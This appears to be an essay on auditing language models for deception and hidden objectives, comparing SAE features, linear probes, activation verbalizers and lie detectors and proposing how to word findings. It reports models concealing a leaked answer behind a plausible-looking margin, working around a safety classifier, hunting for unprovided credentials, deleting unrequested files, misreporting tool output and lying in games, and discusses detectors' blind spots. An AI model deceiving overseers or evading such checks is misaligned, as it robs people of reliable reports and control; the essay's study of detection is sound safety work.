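A model that screens emails for fraud might use a deception feature constantly without deceiving anyone, and another model might deceive people without having such a feature. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. Some of the replies could mislead people, but nothing in the table would mark them as deceptive. Their more realistic comparison is a chess program that has no internal feature for a certain tactic but often uses it because its search finds that the moves work. So even a complete dictionary with no deception feature would not prove that a model never deceives.

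### Criteria for representation and belief

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets three conditions for a pattern of activity in a language model to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. Researchers can test for information with a probe, and for use by removing the information and checking whether the model gets worse at a task that needs it. To test for misrepresentation, they can alter the activations to indicate the wrong thing and check whether the model makes the matching mistake, such as treating an honest email as a scam.

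The misrepresentation condition helps separate deception as a topic from deception as an act, because it requires the auditor to decide whether a feature that activates on fiction is misfiring. An auditor who can't say which activations would be errors hasn't yet said what the feature represents.

To lie, a model must also believe the opposite of what it says. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four criteria for an internal state to count as a belief. The state should be accurate on matters the model can be expected to know. It should be coherent, so that a statement and its negation do not both come out as true. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects. The model should also use it. Uniformity matters a great deal in an audit because a direction that tracks truth in geography might not track it in statements about the model's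 own actions.

Neither set of criteria covers intention. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. An auditor who accuses a model of strategic deception needs evidence about what the model was trying to do as well as what it believed.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Criteria it bears on |
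|---|---|---|
| Activations carry information about deception | A probe separates deceptive from honest text of kinds it was not trained on | Harding's information |
| A feature responds to the topic | The feature is active on many kinds of text about deception and rarely on other text | Harding's information, about the topic only |
| The model uses the feature | Altering the feature changes behaviour in the way its supposed meaning predicts | Harding's use and misrepresentation |
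| The model is deceiving someone | The model believes otherwise, and what it conveys depends on what the other party knows | Herrmann and Levinstein's four, for the belief; neither set for the aim |

Features often respond to a topic even when the model is doing nothing wrong. While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic monitored SAE features for deception and other worrying concepts, and flagged transcripts in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a reference set. It then had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. In one of the remaining transcripts, the model had to delete files but had no tool to do so because of a bug. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while the model considered emptying them.

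### A workaround with two descriptions

In a coding session with an early version of Mythos Preview, a safety classifier (a separate program that screens the model's actions) blocked a script containing a setting that would skip permission checks. The model agreed that the block was right. It then planned to replace the setting with a placeholder and add a comment telling the user to supply the setting at launch. The classifier blocked this too, and the model wrote a script without the setting or the workaround.

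SAE features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active while the model wrote its plan, although the text mentioned none of them. The activation verbalizer's descriptions, however, included the phrase "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern" and presented leaving the setting to the user as the right decision. Anthropic reconciled the two by interpreting the features as tracking only that the model is getting around a check, not whether it thinks this is wrong.

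This is plausible, but the system card describes no test of it. Also, the verbalizer's descriptions come from the first block, while the secrecy features were active later, as the model wrote out the plan. The model could have associated the task with legitimacy at first and the plan with concealment later, in which case both readings would be correct as they stand. The simplest check would be to run the verbalizer on the tokens where the secrecy features were active.

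To test the narrow reading, an auditor could write pairs of transcripts in which the model gets around the same check, once with the user's permission and once despite an explicit ban. Features that track only circumvention should be about equally active in both transcripts, while features that track wrongdoing should be more active in the one with the ban.

Anthropic interpreted features more broadly in another episode, involving a cover-up. It had told the model not to look at certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. The model accidentally saw the answer after running too broad a search, and submitted it without disclosing the leak. No worrying features were active during the search, but features for cheating became active once the answer appeared. In its written reasoning, the model decided that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight".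 At that point, both the SAE and the verbalizer indicated an effort to avoid suspicion. When the model wrote that the leak was unintentional, features for rationalising theft were active, and Anthropic suggested that the model regarded its explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse.

Anthropic took features as evidence of the model's attitude to its conduct when the verbalizer agreed, and as evidence of the conduct alone when the verbalizer disagreed. The features were different in the two episodes, and both interpretations could be correct. But if an auditor always adjusts the meaning of a feature to fit the verbalizer, the two tools can never disagree, and their agreement is no longer evidence.

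The leaked answer is a much better example of a model deceiving someone than the workaround episode. The model knew the exact figure, chose a margin of error to influence how a reader would judge it, and wrote down its reason. An auditor could support an accusation of deception from the transcript alone. In the workaround episode, the comment told the user about the missing setting, so it is hard to say what false belief the user would have had. At most, the model was trying to get something past the classifier.

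Suppose an auditor had asked only whether each tool showed deception in the workaround episode. The verbalizer's description would have been enough to keep deception out of the report under the conjunctive rule, and the secrecy features would have been enough to include it under the disjunctive rule. Neither verdict would have been well founded, because getting around a check, hiding something and thinking an action wrong are three different things. Stegenga would call this incongruity, since the readings are not clearly about the same claim. The robustness rule requires an explanation of the disagreement. Anthropic supplied one, but it is untested, so it shouldn't raise an auditor's confidence very much.

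### An answer the model already had

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues went further in testing an explanation for an episode with Claude Opus 4.6. A user gave the model an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. It had been told that the user could not see the tool's output, but also instructed to report results accurately.

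NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that figure. They also mentioned deception and awareness of an error, but only at the token where the model misreported the answer. The researchers concluded that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem, before the tool ran, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the 91 feature contributed more.

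The graph is good evidence about where the answer came from. It relies on SAE features and gradients instead of generated descriptions, so an invention by the verbalizer could not easily have produced the same result. But the graph doesn't test whether the model intended to mislead. A person who trusts their own arithmetic over a faulty calculator may or may not conceal the disagreement, and their answer comes from their own arithmetic either way.

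The conclusion that there was no plan to deceive is based on earlier NLA descriptions not mentioning deception. This is weak evidence, because the team's NLA could have missed such a plan, just as it missed evaluation awareness even right next to the model's own comments about testing.

An auditor could test each part of the explanation by changing the task. If the model gives its own answer because it has already worked one out, it should tend to report the tool's result on problems it can't solve alone. To test for intention, the auditor could tell the model that the user can see the tool's output. If the model then disclosed the conflict, but still omitted it when the output was hidden, its honesty would seem to depend on what the user could find out.

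Smith and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison to distinguish strategic deception from a learned habit. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a habit, because a strategic deceiver would take the owner's disbelief into account.

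An auditor who reports deception here also needs to specify what false belief the user might have formed. The user received the correct answer to the arithmetic problem but could easily have concluded that the tool had produced it. It would be wrong to report that the model gave a false answer.

### Strengthening a feature to suppress an act

Steering is the usual way to test whether a model uses a feature, but the results can be hard to interpret. In another session, Mythos Preview searched for login credentials that it had not been given. An SAE feature for unsafe and risky code was active at several points. If the feature promoted the search, strengthening it should have made the search more common. Anthropic found that moderately strengthening the feature and suppressing it both made the search less common.

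When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model did not consider searching for credentials and attempted the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic strengthened the feature, the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad behaviour more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

Anthropic's explanation is that such features have a dual role, carrying both the content of a bad action and a negative judgement of it. A simple model shows how this could produce the pattern. Let c be the chance that the model considers the unsafe act and r the chance that it refuses after considering it. The chance that it carries out the act is

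c(1 − r)

Suppose, for illustration, that strengthening the feature raises both c and r. With the feature suppressed, c is 10% and r is 0%, so the model carries out the act 10% of the time. In the ordinary model, c is 60% and r is 10%, so the rate is 54%. With the feature strengthened, c is 90% and r is 80%, so the rate is 18%. To an auditor who only suppressed the feature, it would seem to cause the unsafe act, while to one who only strengthened it, it would seem to prevent the act. Auditors should therefore steer in both directions and at several strengths.

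Anthropic reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to this feature were all negative and intense, such as disgust and rage, which partly supports the idea that the feature includes a negative judgement. The similarity was slight, with cosines of at most 0.13. If the explanation is right, it complicates the narrow reading of the workaround episode, because at least one feature for a bad action also seems to represent disapproval of it. It is unknown whether the secrecy features do the same.

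If a deception feature has two roles, a developer who suppresses it to make a model more honest might also weaken the model's ability to recognise deception and refuse to take part in it.

An effect on behaviour also does not establish what a direction represents. Steering an earlier version of Mythos Preview towards peaceful or relaxed emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. This does not show that the direction for "peaceful" represents destruction. A change in behaviour supports a claim about meaning only if the supposed meaning specifically predicts that change, as in Harding's test for misrepresentation.

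### Deception features that stayed silent

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, looked for deception features in models that were clearly saying false things. They adapted a party game in which players have hidden loyalties. Each model received a made-up record of five rounds, a secret role as leader of the minority side, and a direct question from the other players about which side it was on. The model would win if the other players elected it. All 38 models lied at least once, though Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials.

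The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with a public collection of SAEs. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. Only a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active. They also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features related to deception. Turning these features all the way down did not stop the lies, and neither did turning up the ones they tested that way. Turning down a banana feature, however, could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

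One explanation is that the labels are wrong. A feature that responds to news stories about fraud may be unrelated to a model's own false statements. The game's instructions contain a long discussion of deception, so a feature for the topic should have been active somewhere in the transcript. If the labeled feature was not, its label is too broad even as a description of the topic.

The steering results are weaker evidence than they seem. Turning down a feature that is already inactive may do very little. If several features contribute to the same behaviour and the researchers turned them down one at a time, the remaining features could have compensated. Mentioning bananas is also a much simpler behaviour than lying, since a model can lie without using any particular word.

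It's also debatable whether the models were deceiving anyone. Their instructions were to play ruthlessly to win, the person who assigned the secret role also read the reply, and the other players did not exist. If a deception feature tracked attempts to mislead a real person, it should have stayed inactive. Whether an auditor would record a miss therefore depends on whether they count every false statement as deception or only those meant to mislead a real person. The secrecy feature fits either definition, because the model was keeping a secret within the game.

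In a second experiment, which did not use the labels, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts about trading on inside information and compared SAE activations when it made the trade and when it refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters. But the features that differed most concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These could easily distinguish making a trade from declining one without carrying any information about dishonesty. The experiment therefore gives little support to even the weakest claim about deception, though it might help someone who only wants to detect improper trades.

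### A probe for strategic deception

A linear probe avoids the problem of labels because researchers choose the concept in advance. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built one from pairs of prompts that told a model to be honest or deceptive about simple facts. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes and repeats this design.

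The model's reply was a fact with its last five words removed. The probe learned to separate the two groups using one layer's activations at the last five remaining tokens. It scored a new reply by averaging its scores for all the reply's tokens. The tests included a simulated trader that acts on an inside tip and then hides it from its manager.

The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary chat. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying what appears to be a mistake in the released code. To set the threshold, the code took the top 1% of scores for individual tokens, pooled across the ordinary replies, when it should have taken the top 1% of average scores for whole replies. Pooling gives long replies more weight, so short replies with high averages may have hardly affected the threshold, leaving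 it too low. With the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then tested this probe and other detectors on two kinds of lies. For the first, they told models to lie about trivia the models could answer correctly. For the second, they trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit, reason about it openly, and deny it in their replies. For example, one model believed the user was a woman but claimed to know nothing about the user's gender.

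Two of the other detectors relied on follow-up questions to the model. One was a probe on the activation at the model's yes or no answer to whether it had just lied. The other used the probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. It also gives the chance that the detector ranks a random lie above a random honest reply. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures.

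| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | Ranking, prompted lies | Ranking, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The ranking scores suggest that activations in the trained models still carry some information about lying. The Goldowsky-Dill probe ranks a lie above an honest reply three times in four, but the threshold set on ordinary chat is in the wrong place to separate the two. An auditor could move the threshold, but would need examples of the audited model's lies to know where to put it.

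The difference between the two kinds of lies greatly affects what an auditor may conclude. Suppose 10% of a model's answers in an audit are lies and the false-alarm rate is 1%. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 then catches 5% of the lies.

| Share of lies caught | Chance that a flagged answer is a lie | Chance that an unflagged answer is a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as first reported) | 91% | 0.4% |
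| 73.2% (after the correction) | 89% | 2.9% |
| 5% (trained lies) | 36% | 9.6% |

Correcting the threshold hardly changes how informative a flag is, but it makes an unflagged answer more than six times as likely to be a lie. For lies the model was trained to tell, the absence of a flag is almost no evidence that an answer is honest.

Training may not be the only cause of the drop. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts instead of training to produce the models with a secret about gender, the Goldowsky-Dill probe was still close to chance, while the "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85. So the Goldowsky-Dill probe seems to have trouble with this kind of lie whether it comes from prompting or training, while the "did you lie?" probe has trouble only when the model has been trained to tell it.

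The probes' poor results on trained lies fit earlier findings. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on both prompted and trained lies, and many results were close to chance. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in a month-long competition in July 2026, reports that 19 teams tried to do better there, on a leaderboard inspired by that benchmark.

In tests of prompted lies across 31 open-weight models, all the detectors tended to work better on the more capable models. But the best single-layer detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 on one of the strongest models. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors might be useful alongside other auditing methods, but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

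### Deciding which replies are lies

All these figures depend on researchers having correctly identified which replies were lies. Smith and colleagues doubt that researchers can currently do this well enough to test a detector of strategic deception, and they give three reasons.

A model might say something false without aiming to mislead anyone. If researchers train it to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, it may have learned only a response to the name. In that case, a detector that doesn't flag these answers hasn't missed any strategic deception.

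A model may also be role-playing. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, that cast it as a secret agent whom the president asks about a security breach. It denied the breach, as the benchmark's designers expected, but surrounded the denial with stage directions about its posture and voice. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini. The model may have been writing fiction for a reader who knew it was fiction.

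Finally, a prompt might change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. Gemini's claim to be Qwen contradicts its answers in other conversations, but the claim may have been sincere. So when applying Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, we can't assume that a belief measured in one context holds in another.

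The same doubts apply to models that researchers have trained to hide something. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such open-weight models, including AuditBench, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. An AuditBench model that denies flattering its users may have learned to produce the denial without representing it as false. The evidence is stronger for the model in Anthropic's auditing game, because it also exploited biases that it had not been trained to exploit.

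Cooney and colleagues tried to verify beliefs in their own models by looking for them in the written reasoning and testing whether they affected new tasks. The models trained to assume a gender used that assumption in 60% to 78% of relevant new situations, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. This is partial evidence of the uniformity and use that Herrmann and Levinstein require. But an AI judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on these models, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

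Researchers can test detectors only on lies that at least one method already catches, because proving that a model is lying requires some way of detecting the lie. Every test could therefore leave out the lies that would worry an auditor most, and better data won't easily remove this circularity.

For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from open models in 12 settings. They asked a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and looked for contradictions. When a GPT-5 judge reviewed the results with full information, about 25% of the labels changed.

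Label errors lower a detector's measured score. If a fraction ε of labels is wrong at random and lies and honest replies are equally common, a detector with a true balanced accuracy of A will have a measured score of

½ + (1 − 2ε)(A − ½)

If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect detector would score 0.75. The "did you lie?" probe's measured score of 0.65 on trained lies would correspond to a true score of 0.80. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's score of 0.52 would rise only to 0.54, so random label errors can't explain its result. Errors that are not random could distort the scores more, for instance if most of the supposed lies were reflexes.

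Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 3 on the revised labels to judge whether they had lied. These detectors were whole language models, not linear probes. On the types of lie used in training, the chance that a detector ranked a lie above an honest reply rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. A detector trained on one kind of pretended incapacity worked on another, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Detectors worked better when the new setting looked similar to the training one, which suggests they had learned to recognise the settings more than the lying.

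## How to word a finding and a failure to find

None of these detectors can settle whether a model is deceiving anyone, but an auditor still has to write a conclusion. Outside reviewers have begun to check how well the evidence supports developers' published conclusions.

### Agreeing with a rating but not with the case for it

A recent example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's models. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) highlights this change from the 186-page report.

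The rating depends on eight claims in graded language. The one closest to "no hidden objective found" is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four arguments for it. Anthropic's alignment assessment of the models and experience with earlier models each make such misalignment "unlikely", while the models' actual training and experience with deliberately harmful training processes each make it "somewhat unlikely".

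Four arguments of this strength can add up to "very unlikely" if they don't share a weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each argument alone would lower an auditor's estimate from 50% to the matching figure. If the arguments are independent, together they lower it to 1.8%. If they all depend on the same ability to notice misalignment, it could stay near 20%. Some overlap seems likely, because experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic's assessments would have caught a misaligned one.

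In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

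Evidence from the models' internals therefore played at most a minor part in METR's agreement. This evidence is relevant to the argument from the alignment assessment and to a limitation Anthropic lists, which is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. But a model too weak to cause a catastrophe poses a low risk whether or not it has a hidden objective, so evidence that the risk is low can leave open whether the model has one.

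METR had reached similar split verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because weeks of public use had brought no major incident, but considered several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. Part of that evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no", the same mistake an auditor makes by recording an unclear reading as "absent".

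### What developers now want from interpretability

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, especially detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

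One reason is that auditors can rely less on what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that models have broken into real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking".

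Investigating a known incident and monitoring transcripts both call for narrower claims than "this model represents deception". An investigator can write that a particular feature was active when the model hid a particular fact, and can test whether suppressing the feature changes the outcome. A monitor runs on many transcripts, so its developers can at least measure how often it raises a false alarm. Neither use supports a general claim that something is absent from the model. A complete decomposition might have supported one, but producing one is no longer the team's main aim, so for now auditors will have to word negative findings as the results of a limited search.

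### How accountants word it

Accountants have long had to report that they looked for something and did not find it. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, covers checks on information other than historical financial accounts and distinguishes two levels of assurance.

For reasonable assurance, the accountant reduces the risk of missing a material misstatement to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion on the information itself. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything suggested a misstatement. The usual wording, according to a guide by Ciferi, is that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the information is wrong. If the accountant can't obtain the intended level of assurance and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the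 accountant must disclaim a conclusion or withdraw.

| Accountant's report | What the accountant states | Counterpart in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | The information is right in all material respects | "The model has no hidden objective" |
| Limited assurance | Nothing came up to suggest that it is wrong | "Our methods found no hidden objective" |
| Disclaimer | No conclusion | "Our methods could not settle the question" |

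The fixed wording of assurance reports makes it harder to mistake "not found" for "absent". A single report can also give different levels of assurance on different matters, as a model report in IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) shows. An AI auditor could similarly give a firm conclusion about a deception feature that passed a steering test and a guarded one about hidden objectives in the rest of the model. A disclaimer of conclusion would be appropriate if the auditor's only tool was an SAE that could not have contained the relevant feature.

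But the accountant's sentence gets much of its meaning from shared standards and long experience of which checks catch which errors. Accountants use these to judge whether limited assurance raises readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential", as ISAE 3000 requires. AI auditors have no agreed list of methods, layers or thresholds, and what they know about error rates comes mostly from planted concepts. The agents that investigated Anthropic's planted objective without an NLA or training data could truthfully have written that nothing had come to their attention, but they succeeded so rarely that the statement should hardly have raised anyone's confidence.

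The standard defines engagement risk as the risk of giving an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially misstated, so the term covers only misses. An AI auditor needs to report false alarms as well.

Independence is another difference. Accountants who follow ISAE 3000 must also follow a code of ethics with independence requirements, whereas Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. Still, if a developer can block unfavourable reviews, readers learn less from a favourable one, because they would not have seen an unfavourable one. The terms were better for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared extensive private data and could redact non-public information, but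 METR could disclose whether it had done so. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What a claim should state

A negative finding that Anthropic published in September comes closer to what an auditor should write. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents in July. It then discovered that the search had left out some transcripts with internet access, and found a fourth among them.

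In a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that had them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Readers can see where and how Anthropic looked and how severe an incident had to be to count. They can also see that the search could find known cases, though four cases are a small test. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so incidents elsewhere might look different.

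Claims about a model's internals need more detail, because there are more choices that could have changed the answer.

| What the auditor should state | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|
| The concept, defined by something measurable | Whether a feature for crime fiction would count as deception |
| Every method run, including any that dissented | Whether the auditor selected the readings |
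| The layers and text examined | Whether the concept could have been somewhere else |
| Detection and false-alarm rates on planted concepts | How much either result should change their minds |
| Results of the same search on randomised models | Whether the search would find the concept in almost anything |
| Any steering test and its result | Whether the model uses the concept |
| The rule for combining readings, and when the auditor chose it | Whether the auditor picked the rule for its verdict |

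A report can state the weaknesses of each method and still be readable. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains what fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing can each reveal and where each falls short.

### Choosing the rule before seeing the readings

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) shows how much a finding can depend on choices that look harmless. It re-examined a study of 275 women. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious at the fertile stage of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. The p-value was 0.012, meaning that if there were no real effect, a difference at least this large would occur 1.2% of the time.

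To get this result, the researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, how to estimate a woman's next period, whether a woman dating one partner was single, and whom to exclude. Steegen and colleagues listed reasonable options for each decision, many of them from the same researchers' other papers. There were 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, or 120 after they removed the inconsistent ones. They ran the analysis on all 120, an approach they call a multiverse analysis. Only 7 gave a p-value below 0.05, and 6 would be expected to if there were no real effect.

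An auditor makes similar decisions. Two dictionary sizes, three layers, three thresholds, two sets of transcripts and three rules for combining readings give 108 possible audits of one model. An auditor who chooses among them after seeing the readings could often get the verdict that the developer or a critic wants. Short et al. (2026), in a guide to multiverse analysis, note that such choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis, so readers would find it hard to object to any one of them.

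An auditor who announces in advance that the audit will look for deception also needs to fix the layers, thresholds and combination rule in advance. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016), a reply to work on multiverse analysis, warns that a hypothesis stated in advance can itself lead researchers to construct data that support it. With those choices fixed, the verdict comes from one of the 108 audits, and the auditor can run the others to find out which choices the verdict depends on.

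The share of audits that show a concept shouldn't decide whether it is present. In Anthropic's planted model, the later-layer NLAs missed reward-model bias, so if most of an auditor's 108 combinations had used later layers, most would have been wrong. A multiverse analysis would have been useful there because it would have shown that the answer changed with the layer, which the auditor could then investigate.

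### "This model represents deception"

Suppose an auditor first tries an SAE, a probe and a verbalizer on 100 practice models. Researchers trained 50 of these models to pursue a hidden objective by lying to users, and the other 50 are honest. The figures are illustrative, and for simplicity the same counts apply whether the auditor is looking for lying or for a hidden objective.

| Readings that show the concept | Planted models (of 50) | Honest models (of 50) |
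|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 1 |
| Probe | 40 | 5 |
| Verbalizer | 30 | 10 |
| All three | 9 | 0 |
| At least one | 46 | 14 |
| Probe and verbalizer, but not the SAE | 16 | 2 |

The auditor then examines a new model, and the probe and verbalizer show deception while the SAE does not. Whatever the rule, the statement should begin with the same account of the work:

> We call an answer to a user deceptive if the model contradicts it when we ask the same question neutrally. We looked for signs of deception in the activations at layer 40, in 5,000 customer-service transcripts. We found them with a probe and a verbalizer but not with an SAE. We ran the same search on ten randomised copies of the model and found signs once. Suppressing the probe's direction reduced deceptive answers from 12% to 7%, while suppressing random directions had almost no effect. We chose the definition, methods, thresholds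 and rule before we saw any readings from this model.

Under the conjunctive rule, it would continue:

> Our rule was to report deception only if all three methods showed it. Not all three did, so we make no positive finding. This is weak evidence of honesty, because the rule caught only 9 of 50 practice models that lied.

Under the disjunctive rule:

> Our rule was to report deception if at least one method showed it. Two did, so we report that the model represents deception in the sense above. The same rule flagged 46 of the 50 practice models that lied, but also 14 of the 50 that were honest.

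And under the robustness rule:

> This combination of readings occurred in 16 of 50 practice models that lied and 2 of 50 that were honest, so it was eight times as common in the lying models. The steering result adds some evidence of deception. The SAE missed most of the lying practice models, but it developed a matching feature when we retrained it on text with more lies, so we attribute its differing result to a coverage gap.

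If 10% of models deceive users in this way, the chance that this one does is 8% for a reader who knows only the conjunctive verdict, 27% for one who knows only the disjunctive verdict, and 47% for one who knows which methods agreed. The evidence is the same in all three cases, leaving out the steering and retraining results, but the conjunctive and disjunctive verdicts discard part of it. The report should therefore list every reading, even when a simple rule decides the outcome. The 47% is rough because it depends on just two honest models. Those two cases are consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so the figure could be as low as 20% or as high as 90%.

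### "No hidden objective found"

In another model, none of the three methods shows a hidden objective. The common part of the statement would be:

> We use "hidden objective" to mean an aim that changes the model's answers and that the model denies having. We looked for one in 5,000 customer-service transcripts, using an SAE, a probe and a verbalizer at layer 40. None of the three methods found one. We did not examine other layers, or tasks in which the model acts on its own. We had no candidate objective to test by steering. We chose the definition, methods, thresholds and rule before we saw any readings from this model.

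The random controls are missing because there was no detection to check. Under the conjunctive rule, the statement would end:

> Our rule was to report an objective only if all three methods showed it. Finding no objective under this rule should not reassure anyone, because we also found none in 41 of 50 practice models with a planted objective.

Under the disjunctive rule:

> Our rule was to report an objective if at least one method showed it, and none did. The same search missed 4 of 50 planted objectives and cleared 36 of 50 honest models.

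And under the robustness rule:

> All three methods found no objective in 4 of 50 models with a planted objective and in 36 of 50 honest models, so finding none here favours absence by nine to one. But all three would miss an objective that is inactive at this layer or in these transcripts. If they find natural objectives half as often as planted ones, the result favours absence by only four to three.

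If the prior probability of a hidden objective is 10%, it falls to 8.4% after the conjunctive verdict and to 1.2% after the disjunctive one. Under the robustness rule, it falls to between 1.2% and 7.7%, depending on how closely planted objectives resemble natural ones.

### Whether such statements are too hedged to use

A developer may object that none of this settles whether to release a model. The decision is yes or no, and a page of qualifications gives an anxious or impatient executive a reason to delay the release or ignore the audit.

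Deciding whether to release a model requires both the probability that it has a hidden objective and a judgment of how bad each possible mistake would be. "No hidden objective found" provides neither. If releasing a model with a hidden objective is 100 times as bad as holding back a harmless one, the threshold is about 1%, as before, and a model with a 1.2% probability narrowly fails. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2% and the same model passes. At 7.7%, the model would pass only if releasing it wrongly were less than 12 times as bad. The auditor can estimate the probability, but the developer or a regulator has to decide how bad each mistake would be, and readers can dispute either one.

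A harder objection is that the probability looks more exact than it is. Missing 4 of 50 planted objectives is consistent with a true miss rate from 2% to 19%, so even if the planted objectives were perfectly realistic, the chance of an objective could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.9%. That range includes the 1% limit, and the auditor would have to test more practice models to narrow it. The starting figure of 10% is also a guess, so the auditor should report the nine-to-one ratio as well as the final probability. A reader who starts from 1% would then get 0.1%, and one who starts from 30% would get 4.5%.

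A hurried reader may read only the opening line, so the auditor should put the result and its main weakness there together, for example: "Three methods found no hidden objective in this model, but the same search missed about one in twelve planted objectives."
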